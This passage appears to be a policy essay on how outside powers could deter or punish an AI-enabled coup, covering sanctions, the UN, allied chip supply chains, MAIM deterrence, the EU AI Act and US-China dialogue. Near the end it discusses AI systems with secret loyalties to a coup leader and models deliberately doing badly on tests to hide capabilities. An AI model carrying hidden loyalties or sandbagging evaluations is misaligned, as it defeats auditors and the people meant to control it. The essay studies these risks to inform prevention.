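Even if a coup in the United States or China involved no AI, foreign troops would not restore the ousted government as they did in Sierra Leone, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Economic pressure would also be difficult, because each economy is so large that an embargo would badly hurt the countries imposing it.

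Davidson and colleagues think very fast AI progress might let one country dominate all the others, by giving it new weapons or faster economic growth, or by letting it stop other countries from developing powerful AI. They name the United States as the country at the frontier of AI and China as a possible successor. Someone who seized power in the leading country might therefore end up effectively controlling the rest of the world.

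Enforcement depends heavily on whether an economic lead lasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when every country follows the same path. An economy one year ahead of another is about 9% bigger if output doubles every eight years, but twice as big if output doubles every year. Governments strong enough to put pressure on a new ruler when he took power might no longer be strong enough by the time they had agreed on sanctions.

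Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. If so, outsiders might have no violation to respond to apart from the original coup. The essay is explicitly speculative and deliberately sets aside the possibility of military intervention by other countries. In the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter names a physical attack and a very strong embargo as what could stop such a country. The commenter doubts that the embargo would work, because its success depends on how many factories and raw materials the country needs to start building an economy run by robots, which nobody knows.

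RAND, an American research institute, also sets out the opposing view, which is that early leads in technology have tended to erode because rivals can invest and imitate, and that the main uncertainty is how long this takes. RAND observes that the two sides often rely on competing intuitions. If leads do erode, a usurper in Washington or Beijing would still face other strong states ten years later, and would have some reason to care what they thought of him.

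### A company that controls its government informally

Davidson and colleagues imagine a company whose AI automates its own research and then most other work. The company builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive uses the robots to make an army of small drones and declares himself head of state. Such a seizure would at least be visible, and foreign governments could call it a coup if he counted as a state insider.

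A quieter seizure of power seems harder to deal with. The president and parliament stay in office, elections take place on time, and ministers keep attending OAS meetings. But the army, the tax office and the courts all run on one company's systems, so no minister dares to refuse the company anything. The American aid ban would not apply, because nobody has deposed an elected head of government. The African Union's list of unconstitutional changes does not include this situation either. The Democratic Charter's term "unconstitutional alteration" comes closest to covering it, but the country's own ministers would probably deny that anything was wrong.

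Domestic law might not stop such a seizure of power in time. Davidson and colleagues note that complicated antitrust cases often take years, and that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company has not behaved anti-competitively.

A company is in one respect an easier target than a state, because foreign governments can fine it, freeze its accounts and close their markets to it without deciding who lawfully governs its home country. These penalties work while the company needs foreign income, chips or data centres. They would matter much less once the company could sustain itself with its own factories and its hold over the home government, so regulators would have to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

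### Regional organisations, the United Nations and allies

Regional organisations have the clearest legal power, since their charters already provide for suspending a government after a coup. They have little practical leverage unless neighbours control the country's borders or its access to money, as ECOWAS did in Mali. They might be fairly effective against a small state that rented its AI, particularly if they could persuade the supplier to join the sanctions. The OAS could legally suspend the United States but has little to withhold from it. China belongs to no regional organisation with a comparable rule.

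The United Nations Security Council has much wider powers. It can order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to international peace, as it did over Haiti in 1994. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto such a decision, and a usurper who controlled either country would probably control its veto. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which could refuse to accept the usurper's diplomats' credentials. That would deny him a form of recognition that might matter to his own officials, but it would not take away any of his money or computing power.

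Allied governments have better means of enforcing such a rule than some assume. A company in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and depends on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. Other allies host American bases and share intelligence with the United States. Together they could slow the growth of a usurper's computing power, although the chips already in his data centres would keep working for years.

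Taiwan and the Netherlands would have reason not to enforce such a rule against an American ruler, because both rely on the United States for protection and a ruler who controlled its armed forces could threaten to withdraw that protection. NATO could offer little legal cover, because its founding treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. Even so, allies would probably have more influence in the first weeks than later, because American officers and officials would still be deciding whom to obey, and a united refusal to recognise the new ruler might affect their choice.

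### Deterrence by a rival power

A rival with its own advanced AI and armed forces would be the most capable enforcer against a leading power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such rivals might restrain each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, including cyberattacks, so rivals can threaten to disable a project that could upset the balance of power. A government that expects this has less reason to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on anyone's facilities.

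If a faction seized power in the United States and began racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, China would have a motive and some of the means to stop it. China would be reacting to the AI project rather than the coup, so it would have the same reason to threaten an elected government's project, and no reason to withdraw the threat after an election. A usurper could satisfy China by slowing the project while staying in power.

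The bargain could therefore resemble those that juntas have made over elections, except that the regime would offer restraint in AI instead of a transition timetable. This is an inference from the incentives, and no one, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, has tested it. Such a bargain would benefit the rest of the world if the AI was dangerous, but it would not help the regime's own citizens.

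*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but limited. Deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it, and it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. A usurper with the best AI might be especially good at protecting his data centres from sabotage.

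Deterrence could also make a coup more likely. Davidson and colleagues warn that a threat of war can push governments to put AI into their armed forces hastily, with too little scrutiny of whom it obeys. A country that expected foreign sabotage would face the same pressure.

### What the arrangements of 2026 can do

Governments made or began to enforce several arrangements on AI in 2026. Parts of these could help with the conditions above, though none is an anti-coup rule.

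The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has the most legal force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to public security, fundamental rights or society, so the Commission could try to argue that a model with secret loyalties poses such a risk.

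These powers work best against a company, since they apply to any developer that sells its model in the EU, wherever it is based. They are much less useful against a government, because the act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones that would matter most in a coup. A 3% fine is also minor compared with gaining control of a state, so losing the European market would be the more serious threat.

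In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies and President Donald Trump agreed on measures including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (September 2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Outside auditors could still be useful if they looked for secret loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But the accord is poorly suited to restraining a president, because Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it. Foreign governments have no part in it.

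The dialogue between the United States and China began with an agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that he wanted to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two leaders added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

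Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle cross-border accidents and attacks, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, points out that both governments would first need their own systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Another, Chris McGuire, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

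By November Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That aim would rule out a coup by AI systems acting on their own, but not one by a person who commands them, such as a general whose robots obey only him, because human judgement would still be in command.

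The channel might still give early warning of a seizure that involved hacking across borders. But it connects two governments, so if the president or a minister was behind the seizure, his own officials would be answering questions about it. China also has different ambitions for governing AI. Its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In describing the dialogue, neither country has mentioned how a government comes to power, and the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to want that on the agenda.

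### Whether outsiders would still have leverage

The best reason to expect leverage to survive is that AI depends on physical things that are hard to hide or replace. It runs on chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and no country makes all of the equipment itself. A ruler who replaces his officials with AI would depend on this supply chain instead of on people at home. He also could not replace everyone at once, so in the first days he would still need many soldiers and officials. Davidson himself accepts the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Quick condemnation from abroad could persuade some of them that the new ruler would not last.

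Sanctions work largely by making people unhappy with their rulers. Davidson and colleagues compare AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a government that relied on AI revenue might be too. If the ruler also had automated police and soldiers, he could ignore strikes and protests, and sanctions would impoverish the population without threatening him. AI systems built to obey him unconditionally would do so whether or not other countries recognized his government.

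The case for leverage rests partly on facts, since the supply chain crosses many borders today and soldiers' expectations have mattered in past coups. The case against it relies on conjecture that AI will replace soldiers and workers well enough to make a ruler independent of them, and that one country's lead will keep growing. But the case for leverage also relies on a guess that governments would use the supply chain against a powerful state despite the harm to themselves, and the treatment of Egypt gives little reason to expect that they would.

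These arguments suggest that outsiders would have the most leverage over a state that rents its AI, and more in the first weeks than later. Against a leading AI power, the preventive measures that Davidson and colleagues propose look more useful than any penalty after a seizure of power.

### Promises of elections and of temporary control

Davidson and colleagues expect the leaders of an AI-enabled coup to offer legal and moral justifications, as earlier coup leaders have. They also suggest that someone might seize power believing that the alternative was a global catastrophe or an extreme misuse of AI. Such a person could sincerely promise to keep control only until the danger had passed. This would be a promissory coup with no set end date, and the ruler would decide when the danger was over. Mali's junta similarly cited insecurity to explain its delays.

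A promise of elections would probably still win leniency. Foreign governments would want the new ruler to keep his AI under control, respond on the incident channel and keep supplying their companies. The African Union overlooked the 2021 takeover in Chad while Chad's army was useful against jihadists, and control over the world's most capable AI would be a much bigger reason to stay on good terms.

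A leader who used AI to seize power could easily promise an election and might easily win it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a head of state has sole access to AI that is superhumanly good at persuasion and political strategy, and his party wins by landslides. Observers could watch every polling station in such an election and find no fraud, and the American aid ban could then end. A ban on coup leaders standing for election would be more useful than a rule that only requires an election.

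Even a rule that bars coup leaders from running for office assumes that whoever holds the office also holds the power. If a coup leader stepped down and a rival won the election, the army's AI systems could remain secretly loyal to the coup leader. Foreign governments would see a free election and a new president, and would lift their penalties. They might not learn of the secret loyalty until the AI systems refused a presidential order that the coup leader disliked.

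To rule this out, inspectors would need to find out who the systems obey. They could check fairly easily whether the armed forces use AI from several independent suppliers, and whether large deployments need approval from more than one person. Secret loyalties would be much harder to check for. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. They warn that auditors could still miss a secret loyalty if their AI was weaker than the developer's, and that a model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do.

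Foreign inspectors would struggle most in a leading AI power, which would have better AI than they did and could refuse to let them in. They would do better in a state that rents its AI, because an honest supplier could give them records of how the government had used it.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much detection matters. An attempt is worth 33 × (1 − *q*) to a plotter who intends to break his promise, where *q* is the chance that outsiders find out. If he has to postpone an election openly, outsiders will almost certainly notice, and with *q* at 0.9 the attempt is worth only 3.3. If he can hold the election and keep control through secret loyalties that inspectors find one time in five, *q* is 0.2 and the attempt is worth 26.4.
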